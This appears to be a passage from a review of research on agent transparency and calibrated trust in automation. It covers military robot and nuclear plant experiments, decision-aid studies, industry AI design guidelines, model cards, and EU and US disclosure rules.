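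A direct test of the 2014 claim has to vary the agent's reliability as well as the display. Wright, Chen and Shan Lakhmani did this in a third experiment with the squad robot. In some conditions, the robot occasionally misread the squad's actions. For example, when the soldiers got down to crawl under an obstacle, it treated this as a response to enemy fire and took evasive action instead of driving around the obstacle. In some conditions, the display also showed the underlying logic behind the robot's goal, reasons and predictions.

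According to Cha and colleagues, the errors lowered participants' trust. Participants kept rating the robot as less reliable even when it made no mistakes, though less so as it continued to work well. They also became less confident in their ability to judge its reliability, and this effect lasted. Neither the errors nor the deeper logic affected their performance, workload or understanding of the robot's current state and reasons.

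These results show that people trust a robot less after seeing it fail, which researchers already knew from the milk plant studies. According to the 2014 claim, the errors should have lowered trust further when participants could see the logic behind them, but Cha and colleagues attribute the fall in trust to the errors alone. The task was also so easy that no display could have improved performance much. The claim remains sensible advice about what to aim for, but the experiment does not confirm it as a prediction.

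### Two-way transparency

The squad robot's error with the crawling soldiers also shows a limit of the original model. The robot's display included a symbol for how the robot interpreted the squad's activity, so a soldier could have noticed the mistake but had no way to correct it. Chen, Selkowitz and colleagues briefly described an expanded model in *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* in 2017, and the 2018 review set it out in full. In the expanded model, people also convey their goals, reasons and expectations to the agent.

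The three levels now form a loop. When the supply robot chooses the eastern path, that choice determines which constraints matter and what outcome to predict. If the robot gets stuck in mud, its progress no longer matches the prediction, so it has to make a new plan with the goal of getting out. It can use its record of the mud to choose a different path on its next trip. The soldier can intervene at any point by changing the goal, telling the robot that the bridge is safe, or warning it that the journey will take longer than predicted. To do this well, she has to know what the robot has taken into account, so the original three levels are still necessary.

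Chen and colleagues hoped that two-way communication would also reduce complacency and excess information, since an operator could ask for what she needs instead of receiving everything. They cite a 1997 study by Smith, McCoy and Layton of a system that helped people plan flights. Of the participants who saw a poor recommendation from the system before exploring the problem themselves, 36 percent adopted it. Someone who first had to tell the system her own goals and constraints might be less likely to accept a poor recommendation. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the review includes no test of it. The squad robot's display still lacked the controls for two-way communication. Chen and colleagues suggested adding a chat box to the IMPACT simulation, which would have required either extensive training for operators or an agent that could reliably interpret ordinary language.

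The idea that transparency should cover the team as well as the agent owes much to Joseph Lyons, who published a model of human-robot transparency in 2013, a year before the SAT model. Lyons emphasised that people and robots should share awareness of the situation and of each other's intent. One of the several dimensions in his model concerns teamwork, and requires the robot to make clear which tasks are its own, which belong to the person and which need both. The original SAT model covered only what an agent should reveal about itself. A soldier could know the supply robot's goal, reasons and predictions and still assume that it was watching the path behind the squad, when its designers had left that task to her.

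## Reviews and replications of transparency displays, 2019 to 2026

US Army researchers and their partners ran most of the early experiments on the SAT model, usually with students, and their results did not always agree. Other researchers then collected the findings and ran their own experiments, including some with licensed nuclear plant operators, to find out whether transparent displays help in other laboratories and other jobs.

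### One level, many displays

In a 2017 report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, Bhaskara compared the first Army experiments. Showing an agent's reasons generally improved operators' performance, but in some experiments further information made it worse. The results on trust and usability conflicted. Mercado's participants rated both higher when the display included uncertainty, but showing it did not raise trust in the squad robot or make Stowers's interface more usable.

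*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), itself a review, summarises two reviews from 2020. Bhaskara, Michael Skinner and Shayne Loft found emerging evidence that people use automation more accurately when it is more transparent, but adding transparency did not consistently improve performance. Bhaskara concluded that too much information may overwhelm operators. It is also possible that the displays had little in common except the names of their transparency levels. Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi and Greg Jamieson judged the attempts to validate transparency models largely incomplete or inconclusive, partly because researchers had assigned different information to the same SAT level.

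RoboLeader's message "Dense fog ahead" and the IMPACT project's divided circle of weighted factors both count as level 2 transparency, which means showing the system's reasons. An operator can read the message at a glance but has to study the circle, so if an experiment shows that level 2 helps, a designer still needs to know what was on the screen.

### Results by the operator's task

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments in safety-critical fields that compared more and less transparent designs and measured situation awareness, workload or performance. Of 1,575 papers published between 2000 and January 2021, 17 qualified, the oldest from 2014. Nine were military, and eight used the SAT model. The reviewers grouped the 17 papers by what participants had to do.

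| Participants' task | Studies | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject an agent's proposals | 6 | Measured in one study, with mixed results | Unchanged | Mostly better choices, mixed response times |
| Supervise automation and step in | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower or unchanged | Mostly better, with one clear exception |
| Only watch | 6 | Some signs of improvement | Mostly unchanged | Hardly measured |

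The results were clearest for proposals. In three studies, participants with a more transparent display accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones, but a fourth study found no effect. The favourable results for supervision come from fewer researchers. A single team wrote two papers on unmanned aircraft, and Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson published three nuclear experiments together, two of which had favourable results. The results for watching were weak, as expected, because those participants had no decisions to make.

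Only two of the 17 studies found the increase in workload that Chen and colleagues had expected. In one, participants looked at the display for longer at a time. In the other, they reported more physical workload, which the researchers attributed to the extra text. A later experiment from another laboratory, reported in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022), asked pairs of students to place crime-prevention resources on a map of Denver with an agent's help. The agent's explanations affected trust but not mental demand.

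Van de Merwe and colleagues could only count favourable and unfavourable outcomes, because many studies reported too few statistics to combine. Counting makes real benefits look unreliable, because if a display helps and each experiment has an even chance of detecting this, about half will report no effect. Twelve of the 17 studies used people without professional experience of the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

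### Two meta-analyses with different answers

A meta-analysis avoids the counting problem by averaging effect sizes. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises the results of one by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. Transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, and it improved situation awareness. It also made people depend more on the automation, which helps only when the automation is right.

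Rajabiyazdi reached a more cautious result in a meta-analysis of ten studies. She could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average in comparable studies. This result and the other one conflict less than they seem to, because failing to establish a benefit does not show that there is none. Sargent and colleagues also defined transparency broadly, including displays of the raw data behind the advice, the automation's confidence in its judgment, and instruction about its algorithms.

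An average is harder to establish when the effects themselves differ from study to study. If *k* studies of equal size each have a sampling error *s*, and the true effects have a standard deviation *τ*, the standard error of the average is

$$
SE = \sqrt{\frac{s^2+\tau^2}{k}} .
$$

Suppose ten studies show an average benefit of 0.4 standard deviations, and *s* is 0.2. If *τ* is also 0.2, the standard error is 0.09 and the benefit is clearly significant. If *τ* is 0.8, the standard error is 0.26 and the same average is not significant.

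Even if the average effect were known to be 0.4, a spread (*τ*) of 0.8 would mean that about three displays in ten made performance worse, assuming normally distributed effects. A designer would therefore have to test her own display, whichever meta-analysis she believed.

### Nuclear operators and the plant-wide agent

Van de Merwe and colleagues describe three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, which are valuable because the participants were licensed nuclear plant operators. In the first two, the automation controlled individual components, much like the pump controller in the milk plant. The more transparent design showed automatic activity next to the component concerned, offered separate displays for closer monitoring, and announced what the automation was doing.

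With this design, operators responded faster to plant upsets, detected more deviations, achieved more of their goals and found the task less complex. In the first experiment, the announcements identified only the failed equipment, and situation awareness did not change. In the second, they also gave the reason for the failure, and operators reported better awareness. This is only weak support for Lee and See's advice to show process, because the operators rated their own awareness, and such ratings may measure confidence more than knowledge.

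In the third experiment, an agent ran the whole plant through a cold start-up while the operators monitored it and stepped in when it was interrupted. Two extra displays showed the agent's current step, its alerts, and its completed and upcoming actions. Without them, operators had to work out what was happening from the plant's readings. The extra displays did not improve awareness, workload or the achievement of goals. Operators who had them detected fewer deviations in the plant and verified less information.

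Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators may not have had the capacity to monitor both the agent and the plant, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. For example, an operator who checks a pressure reading every 10 seconds will always see a deviation that stays visible for 12 seconds. If a third of her checks go to the agent's display instead, she checks the pressure every 15 seconds and misses one such deviation in five. The Canadian combat experiment gives this explanation some support, since soldiers relied on the aid more appropriately when the reliability display was part of the aid's answer than when it was separate.

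Verification may also have dropped because operators who could follow the agent step by step trusted it more and therefore checked the plant less. This would fit the greater dependence that Sargent and colleagues found. Eye tracking could help to separate the two explanations. If the displays drew attention away from the plant, operators would look at the plant less and the agent more, but if operators were complacent, they would check both less.

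The third experiment changed the automation, the operators' role and the way information appeared all at once, so it is unclear which change removed the benefit. A better test would present the same information about the plant-wide agent in two ways, inside the ordinary plant displays and on separate screens, and compare the results. Until someone runs that test, manufacturers should not assume that what works for a pump controller will work for an agent that executes the whole procedure.

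### Advice on which vehicle to send

Loft, Monica Tatasciore and their colleagues at the University of Western Australia have tested transparency repeatedly with nearly the same task, which makes their results easier to combine. Participants choose between two unmanned vehicles for a mission. A decision aid called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as plan A and lists the other as plan B. The right choice depends on conditions along the route and on three weighted factors: travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover the vehicle.

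Suppose travel time counts for 80 percent of the decision. Vehicle 1 needs 30 minutes and vehicle 2 needs 38, but a storm will delay vehicle 1 by 14 minutes, so vehicle 2 is better. A Recommender that doesn't account for the storm proposes vehicle 1. The plainer display shows only how heavily the Recommender weighted each factor. The fuller display also shows its calculation, which includes a 30-minute bar for vehicle 1 with no storm symbol above it. A participant who compares the bar with the map can find the mistake.

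Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students complete 100 missions with each display. The Recommender was right in 75 missions out of 100. About half of the students saw no information beyond the two displays, and their average scores translate into these numbers of errors:

| Errors in 100 missions | Plainer display | Fuller display |
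|---|---|---|
| Rejected a good plan | 11 | 7 |
| Accepted a bad plan | 7 | 7 |

Participants using the fuller display accepted four more good plans but rejected practically no more bad ones. They also decided about a second faster and reported less workload and more trust.

The researchers nevertheless found better discrimination between good and bad advice. They measured it with signal detection theory, as Wang and his colleagues had done with the combat aid:

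$$
d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H)+z(F)\,] .
$$

*H* is the share of good plans a participant accepts, *F* is the share of bad plans accepted, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a lower *c* means a stronger tendency to agree. With the fuller display, *H* rose from 0.85 to 0.91, while *F* fell only from 0.28 to 0.27. Based on these averages, *d′* rises from 1.62 to 1.95 and *c* falls from −0.23 to −0.36. About nine tenths of the increase in *d′* comes from the change in *H*.

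*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six of the group's experiments and found the same pattern. The fuller display led people to accept more good advice, decide faster and report less workload, but it did not help them reject bad advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with advice in general. A higher *d′* is therefore poor evidence of safety when accepting a bad plan can kill someone and rejecting a good one only wastes fuel.

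Transparency has had mixed effects on how well people reject bad advice. Eloy and colleagues describe an experiment by Hussein and others with a simulated swarm of drones, in which trust that came from transparency increased correct rejections. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara, Loft and others, however, participants given more transparency rejected less bad advice and were worse overall at telling good advice from bad. The effect probably depends on how easily people can find a mistake in the particular display and whether they look for one.

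### Varying reliability and time pressure

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, assigned 193 participants to a Recommender that was right either 65 or 90 percent of the time. One display showed the Recommender's final scores for each vehicle, and a fuller one also showed how the Recommender had calculated them. Participants chose a plan and judged whether the Recommender's information was accurate.

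When participants saw only the final scores, they did worse on good plans if the aid was less reliable, but when the calculation was visible, they did about equally well at either level of reliability. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency removed the disuse that unreliable automation causes. But the study also counted participants as having failed if they accepted a good plan and misjudged the information behind it. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better detection of errors in the information, not less disuse. Detecting these errors is also useful, especially for operators whose job is to verify advice.

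Transparency did not protect people from the more reliable aid's mistakes. Participants who saw the calculation rejected 76 percent of bad plans when the aid was 65 percent reliable, but only 65 percent when it was 90 percent reliable. Among those who saw only the final scores, reliability made no difference to the rejection rate. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people examined the calculation less closely when the aid was usually right. Moray's defence of infrequent checking also applies here, because making mistakes easier to find does not make rare ones worth looking for.

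*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* reports a test in which participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. With less time, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. The fuller display improved accuracy overall but did not offset the effect of time pressure. Someone who needs most of the 12 seconds to read the map has little time to compare it with the Recommender's calculation.

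### Stated confidence and displays on request

A designer might draw attention to doubtful advice by showing the Recommender's confidence. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tried this with the other half of their students. The display for each mission labelled the Recommender "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", which the students knew meant 90 and 60 percent. The advice was right at those rates, and each label appeared on half of the missions.

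The students used the labels, accepting more advice when the Recommender's confidence was high and checking longer when it was not. But when confidence was high, they accepted more bad plans as well as more good ones. Overall, they did no better than students without labels, whichever display they had.

The practice results of students in this group suggest that they could have gained more. They were right 82 percent of the time in unaided practice and 83 percent with the plainer display. If their unaided accuracy had stayed the same, they would have been right in about 86 percent of missions by always accepting highly confident advice and otherwise deciding alone. Part of the shortfall came from missions with highly confident advice, where they were right about 86 percent of the time but would have reached 90 percent by accepting every recommendation.

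McGuirl and Sarter's pilots benefited from seeing the aid's confidence live, but Tatasciore and colleagues mention that pilots commonly reported always disagreeing with low-confidence advice, even though it was sometimes correct. When confidence is low, it is better for pilots to weigh the evidence themselves than to disagree automatically, because they will sometimes reach the same answer as the aid. Training for a confidence display should therefore teach people what to do at each confidence level as well as what the levels mean.

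Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested a simple form of the information on request that Chen and colleagues had favoured. In two experiments, they let 73 and 88 students choose between the plainer and the fuller display. The students chose the fuller one in 39 percent of missions in the first experiment and 43 percent in the second, and several never chose it. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but a larger penalty for mistakes made no difference. Their decisions were no more accurate when they had the choice than with either fixed display.

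The fuller display did not significantly improve discrimination overall in either experiment, so this is not a decisive test of Chen's idea. In the second experiment, students who used it in the first block of missions gained no advantage, but those who used it in the last block clearly did. People may need practice before a detailed display helps them, so an experiment or product trial that ends after the first hour could underestimate its benefit.

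In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested the extra information with and without a recommended plan. The information improved decisions only when the screen also recommended a plan, even though participants seemed to examine it more closely without one. The researchers had expected it to help most when there was no recommendation. Together with the unchanged rejection rates, these results suggest that participants used the fuller display mainly to confirm a proposal quickly. A designer who wants users to catch bad advice may have to mark the discrepancy directly, for example by highlighting a storm that appears on the map but is missing from the calculation.

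### Is the guidance too general to build from?

Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who study how people and robots work together, object that designers can't decide what to build just from knowing the factors of trust. A controller may compute forty intermediate values, and a designer advised to reveal its process must still choose which of them to show. The disagreement over the SAT levels supports the objection, since researchers who followed the same model produced quite different displays.

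Johnson and Bradshaw propose starting from interdependence, the ways a person and a machine depend on each other to do a job. The designer divides the job into steps and asks, for each one, who can do it, who could help, and what each would need from the other. The answers become requirements for observability (each can see what matters about the other's state), predictability (each can anticipate what the other will do), and directability (each can influence the other).

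In the milk plant, the pump controller corrects the flow faster than an operator can, but only the operator knows that the supply will fluctuate at noon, when a new tanker arrives. The panel should show that the controller assumes a steady supply, let the operator enter the change, and show how the controller will respond. Most of the forty values can stay off the screen. The analysis also adds a requirement that is not in Lee and See's list, which is that the operator must be able to correct the controller's assumption.

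Defenders of the guidelines can reply that Lee and See never offered a specification, and that their advice to relate a machine to its users' goals and context already requires some analysis of the job. A list that applies to pumps, cockpits and decision aids must leave the details to people who know the particular work. The list also remains useful alongside interdependence analysis. If that analysis shows that the operator must decide whether to take over when the supply fluctuates, she still needs to know how well the controller performs in that condition.

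The alternative also lacks evidence, as Van de Merwe and colleagues found no experiment on Johnson and Bradshaw's model that met their criteria. However, they reached a similar view from their own results, arguing that the division of tasks between person and agent determines what information the person needs. For a tool that helps ships avoid collisions, they suggest a display that follows the stages by which people process information. It would mark the objects the tool has detected, classify them, indicate which could cause a collision, and highlight the best of the possible manoeuvres. They add that researchers still have to establish whether such stages are a suitable basis for setting requirements.

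The objection is right about the guidelines as a design method, but it does not refute them as a description of what operators need to know. A designer can use interdependence analysis to choose what a display shows and the guidelines to check for gaps, such as a missing record of past failures. To test whether this produces better displays, researchers could have two teams design displays for the same control room, one using the guidelines alone and the other using the analysis as well. They could then count how often operators accept bad advice and reject good advice with each display.

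## AI design guidelines, model documentation and law, 2019 to 2026

Johnson and Bradshaw complained that general advice does not tell designers what to build. A software practitioner quoted in Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, a web page for designers, made a similar complaint that AI design had no "real rules" and few tools. From 2019, companies and researchers published guidelines for products such as music recommenders, e-mail filters and symptom checkers. People use these products without training, and the software can change overnight. Some of the new guidelines cite Lee and See, while others give similar advice without citing them.

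### Microsoft's 18 guidelines

The page is based on *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, a 2019 study by Amershi, Weld and colleagues. They started with 168 pieces of advice from AI products, company guidelines, public articles and academic papers, and sorted them into 35 concepts. They dropped those that were too vague, too specific or not particular to AI, which left 20. Eleven members of the team looked for examples of these in 13 products, then merged, split and cut guidelines until they had 18.

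Three of the 18 guidelines resemble Lee and See's purpose, performance and process. Guideline 1 is to make clear what the system can do, guideline 2 how well it can do it, and guideline 11 why it did what it did. This is only a resemblance, because Amershi and her colleagues do not cite Lee and See. They name Eric Horvitz's 1999 principles for systems in which a person and a program share control as a predecessor, and match eight of their guidelines to his.

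Guideline 1 is also narrower than purpose. An activity tracker that lists the steps, distance and calories it measures follows the guideline, even if its users never learn what its engineers assumed about how people walk. One participant in the study noticed such an assumption in a navigation app. It had no setting for walking speed, which implied that it was designed for healthy users. The participant reported this under the guideline on social bias, since none of the 18 guidelines covers disclosure of a product's design basis.

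To test the list, Amershi and colleagues asked 49 designers, researchers and other practitioners to examine 20 popular products and find places where each product followed or broke each guideline. After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, they had 785 examples:

| Participants' judgement | Examples |
|---|---|
| The product follows the guideline | 313 |
| The product breaks it | 277 |
| Neutral | 89 |
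| The guideline does not apply | 106 |

The products mostly followed guideline 1. They broke guidelines 2 and 11 more often than they followed them, though both seemed just as relevant. One music service got credit under guideline 2 for the phrase "we think you'll like", which implies that a recommendation could be wrong but not how likely that is. A navigation app failed it because it never showed, on arrival, how accurate its forecast had been. The participant who made this criticism had independently asked for a display of past performance.

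The study shows that practitioners can recognise the guidelines in many products, but it did not measure how users behaved, so it does not show that following the guidelines leads to better reliance. Participants could also earn up to 20 dollars more by supplying screenshots of examples, which gave them a reason to find an example even where a guideline hardly applied. Guidelines 1 and 2 began as one piece of advice, to set appropriate expectations, and five of 11 experts still had trouble telling them apart after the final rewording.

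Most of what the 18 guidelines add to the 2004 list concerns control and change. Users should be able to dismiss the system, correct it and set what it monitors, which is close to what Johnson and Bradshaw call directability. When the user's goal is unclear, the system should do less, for example by offering three or four words instead of completing the sentence. Designers should update the system cautiously and tell users when its capabilities change.

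Software updates complicate the recommendation to show past performance, because the record can include results from earlier versions. Suppose a navigation app has forecast the arrival time correctly on 188 of 200 trips, or 94 percent. An update then lowers its true success rate to 80 percent. After 50 more trips, the full record is 228 of 250, or 91 percent, although the current version is wrong on about one trip in five. Restarting the record with each update would give a more accurate picture of the current version, but the record would cover few trips in the first weeks.

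Amershi and colleagues left "build trust" out of their guidelines as too vague to design for, and "establish that the bot is not human" as too specific to one kind of product. They also left out advice that a designer can follow only by changing the underlying model, which excludes Lee and See's recommendation to simplify the algorithms. These choices make the guidelines easy to check on a screen.

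### Google's advice on calibrated trust

Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team publishes a guidebook for product designers. Its chapter *Explainability + Trust* lists Lee and See's paper as a reference and aims for calibrated trust, where users know when to trust a prediction and when to apply their own judgement. The chapter defines trust differently from Lee and See, as a willingness to take a risk in the hope of a benefit, and bases it on ability, reliability and benevolence.

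In its best examples, users get a warning when they need it. When a running app recommends an evening route, for instance, it should tell the runner that it is past six and that the recommendations don't include data on street lights, rather than just "Be careful on your evening run." She may know which streets are dark, so she can supply the missing information. She probably wouldn't see the same warning before her run if it were in the app's terms of service.

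In another example, Google PAIR suggests telling new users of a plant identification app that three quarters of its training pictures show North American plants and one quarter South American ones. This is part of the app's design basis, and it gives a hiker in Peru a reason to doubt the app's identifications. But he can't work out from the mix of training pictures how often the app is wrong about South American plants. Following Lee and See's advice to relate performance to context would require separate error rates for the two continents.

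The designers may also have tuned the app to miss as few poisonous plants as possible, at the price of more false warnings. Engineers describe this choice with two quantities:

$$
\text{recall} = \frac{\text{poisonous plants flagged}}{\text{all poisonous plants}}, \qquad
\text{precision} = \frac{\text{poisonous plants flagged}}{\text{all plants flagged}} .
$$

Suppose hikers photograph 1,000 plants, of which 50 are poisonous, and the app flags 49 of these along with 190 harmless ones.

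| App's answer | Plants | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Poisonous" | 239 | 49 | 20.5 percent |
| "Harmless" | 761 | 760 | 99.9 percent |
| All answers | 1,000 | 809 | 80.9 percent |

The app's recall is 98 percent, but its precision is only 20.5 percent. A hiker who reads only that it is "81 percent accurate" will trust its warnings too much and its reassurances too little. A one-sentence statement of purpose, explaining that the designers preferred flagging a harmless plant to missing a poisonous one, moves the hiker's trust in the right direction in both cases, which the average accuracy figure cannot do.

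On process, Google PAIR recommends partial explanations, which cover only what affects the user's decision and leave out what is unknown or too complex. A general explanation describes the whole system ("This app uses color, leaf shape, and other factors"), and a specific one gives the grounds for a single answer. Lee and See asked designers to show the machine's intermediate results. A partial explanation often reveals less, but it may be the best a designer can offer for a large learned model, since even the model's developers may not know how it reached an answer.

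The chapter says designers can show confidence scores as categories, as several alternative answers, as numbers or as graphics, but should leave them out if they do not affect what the user does. The difference between 85.8 and 87 percent, for example, is unlikely to change a user's decision. If designers use categories, they should make clear what the user should do under each. This is sensible, given the pilots who always disagreed with low-confidence advice.

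Google PAIR does not always keep to its aim of calibrating trust. Its chapter opens by claiming that explanations are critical for building trust, and later recommends pointing to sources that users already trust in order to "jump-start" trust in a new product. It also suggests that user researchers ask how much a person trusts a recommendation and what would increase that trust. A team that relied on the answers would treat higher trust as a success in itself, as the researchers behind the squad robot did.

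The chapter also includes a commercial argument for calibration. A user who learns that a prediction may be wrong trusts that prediction less, but may use the product more in the long run because it disappoints her less often. Honest displays would then be profitable. This is a conjecture, and it is weakest for products whose users never discover the errors.

### Cues and the people who read them

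Of the texts discussed here, Liao and Sundar's *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) draws most on Lee and See (2004). Liao and Sundar call their perspective "most directly informed" by that paper. They rename performance, process and purpose, its three bases of trust, as ability, process integrity and intention benevolence. Their model, MATCH, separates a system's actual qualities from the cues through which people perceive them, such as an accuracy figure, an explanation, a certificate, a customer's rating or the look of the screen.

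People either assess a cue's content carefully or apply a rule of thumb, such as "machines are more reliable than people" or "a system that explains itself must be competent". They tend to use the rule of thumb when they lack the knowledge, time or motivation for careful assessment. This is one possible reason Dzindolet's students relied more on an aid after hearing why it made errors, even when they should not have.

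Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if the maker uses it truthfully, it reflects a real quality of the system, and it leads the intended users to well-calibrated trust. Researchers can check the last condition by changing that quality and seeing whether trust changes with it. If an accuracy figure is a good cue, people who see it should trust a model that is right 90 percent of the time more than one that is right 60 percent. An explanation that raises trust equally in both models fails this test.

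*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* uses the example of an invented app called HealthChecker, which suggests a diagnosis from a list of symptoms. Eric is a patient who likes new technology, and Jessie is a family doctor who is cautious about AI. Both see the same suggestion, but only Jessie can use it to judge the app's ability, by comparing it with her own diagnosis. Eric may take the suggestion as confirmed if it agrees with what he already suspected. Showing him several candidate diagnoses and the uncertainty about them may help. Error rates are only moderately useful to either of them for judging the app, because neither knows what counts as a good rate, so the makers should also show an acceptable range.

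The app's sleek design and chatbot also raise users' trust, although neither is related to the quality of the diagnoses. Liao and Sundar classify them as irrelevant cues, which designers should tone down for new users if people rely on the app too much. This gives design teams a way to act on Lee and See's warning about conversational partners.

HealthChecker is a thought experiment, so the ratings of its cues are predictions. But comparing Eric and Jessie shows a gap in the older guidelines, which assumed an operator with a job and some training. A display that passes a test with doctors may still fail with patients, and a company that tests it only with doctors will miss that failure.

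The condition of truthfulness is difficult to enforce, since a maker can print any accuracy figure it likes. Liao and Sundar borrow an idea from evolutionary psychology about how people and animals signal their qualities: a signal is reliable if those with less of the quality cannot afford it. They suggest that the industry should prefer expensive cues, such as audits, full documentation and certificates from established review boards. Expense alone is not enough, however. If a company gains *B* from users' trust, a cue separates good products from poor ones only when

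$$
c_{\text{good}} < B < c_{\text{poor}},
$$

where the two costs are those of showing the cue with a good and with a poor product. Take a gain of 3 million dollars. A strict audit might cost the maker of a good product 1 million, while the maker of a poor one would have to repair it first, for 5 million, and so stays away. A charming animated assistant that costs 2 million with either product is expensive and signals nothing. Liao and Sundar themselves add that costly cues could push small companies out of the market.

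### Clinical tools and the rules of conversation

Benda, Novak and colleagues (2021), in *Trust in AI*, observe that few predictive systems have entered routine clinical practice and that trust is one of the obstacles. Citing Lee and See, they argue for appropriate trust rather than simply more trust, based on a tool's purpose, its process for making recommendations and its performance in the given context. Performance in context is the most useful of these to a hospital, because a tool that did well on patients elsewhere may do worse on the hospital's own. The article argues for an adapted model but does not test it.

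*Six Guidelines for Trustworthy, Ethical and Responsible Automation Design* (Jelínek, Schlicker and de Visser, 2025), the most recent of these texts, opens by citing Lee and See. Its six guidelines are all meant to help users assess a system's trustworthiness accurately. They draw partly on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held in 1975 that people in conversation expect each other to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as is needed and no more.

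Grice's maxims are useful for criticising an interface message. For example, RoboLeader's message "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour" was true, relevant and short, but not clear.

Jelínek and colleagues want users to rely on a recommendation only when it is correct. This standard can be used to score performance over many decisions, but nobody can meet it every time. In the harbour example, an operator in clear air should always follow an aid that is right in 95 percent of cases, so she will accept a wrong answer once in 20. A better display of reliability could prevent that error only if it also marked the case where the aid was wrong.

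### What became of the 2004 recommendations

Three of the texts are detailed enough to set beside Lee and See's list.

| Recommendation of 2004 | Microsoft's guidelines | Google's trust chapter | MATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust, not greater trust | None | Calibrated trust as the aim | Calibration as a condition for good cues |
| Past performance | How often the system may err | Average confidence, examples of typical errors | Accuracy figures, other users' ratings, audits |
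| Process and intermediate results | Reasons for what the system did | Partial explanations | Explanations that the users can assess |
| Simpler algorithms and operation | None | None | None |
| Purpose, design basis and range | What the system can do | Strengths, limits, training data, what it optimises | Documentation of intended use |
| Training | None | Introduction for new users, trial use, public education | Training in sound rules of thumb |
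| Care with human-like features | None | None | Chatbot form as an irrelevant cue |

Only the row on simpler algorithms is empty in every column. Google PAIR simplifies the explanation but not the model, which is understandable because product designers usually receive a finished model from another team. The companies have thus chosen the more capable system in the old trade-off with simplicity, without running the experiment that was already missing in 2004, a comparison with a simpler system.

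The row on past performance contains less than it appears to, because an average from the maker's tests predicts how the system will perform, while Lee and See wanted operators to see how it had performed. A doctor who uses HealthChecker would learn more from a list of its last 50 suggestions for her own patients, with the final diagnoses beside them. The closest thing to such a list in the three texts is other doctors' ratings.

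### Model cards and system cards

A second group of texts deals with documents that accompany a system. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the best-known format, the model card, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A developer releases this short document with a trained model. It covers the model's intended uses and users, unsuitable uses, data, performance measures, and results broken down by groups of people and by conditions such as lighting.

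The breakdown relates performance to context, as Lee and See recommended in 2004. A face analysis model that is 95 percent accurate overall might be 98 percent accurate on well-lit pictures and 80 percent on dark ones, and the card would show the figures for both conditions. The list of unsuitable uses corresponds to their advice to show the automation's range of applications.

Developers of large language models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, now publish system cards, which describe a whole product, including its safeguards. These are much longer, and much of their content covers dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour in tests. This helps outsiders judge whether the company should have released the system, but it is less useful to an accountant who wants to know how often the system misreads an invoice. A general system also has no single purpose against which she could check her own use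 of it.

### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions for use to deployers, the organisations or professionals that use the systems. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. High-risk systems include many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the deployer can expect, and the known circumstances that may reduce that accuracy.

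These duties do not apply yet. They were to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), amendments have moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The United States went further for predictive tools supplied by developers of certified health record systems. A January 2024 rule from the federal office for health information technology required these developers, from January 2025, to make available 31 items of information about each tool, called "source attributes".

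| Basis | Model card | Article 13 | US source attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended uses and users, unsuitable uses | Intended purpose, risks from foreseeable misuse | Intended patients, users and role in the decision, uses to avoid |
| Performance | Results by group and condition | Expected accuracy and what may affect it | Validity and fairness in tests |
| Process | Type of model, training data | Means of explaining the output, where applicable | Inputs and training data |

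In December 2025 the same US office proposed removing these requirements, which it called model cards, as part of a wider cut to its certification rules. A hospital that depends on the information should check whether the change has become final, and could write the same requirements into its contracts either way.

All three formats cover performance, process and purpose, at least in outline. None requires a running record of how the system performs for the person using it. Such a record can't exist when the developer writes the document, so the software has to produce it.

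### The name "Autopilot"

Many people know a product's name but have never read its instructions. Tesla called a driver assistance system Autopilot. The system steers within the lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to watch the road throughout, as Tesla's manual said.

In 2019 Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation funded by insurers, surveyed about 2,000 drivers on what they would consider safe when using driver-assistance systems they knew only by name. With "Autopilot", 48 percent thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33 percent for each of the other four names. One of those four was Super Cruise, which General Motors had designed for hands-free driving on certain motorways. The names gave drivers almost the opposite impression of how the systems were meant to be used.

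The survey measured only people's opinions about a name, and owners may correct their misconceptions once they drive. But it isolates the effect of the name from every other cue, which no study of crashes can do.

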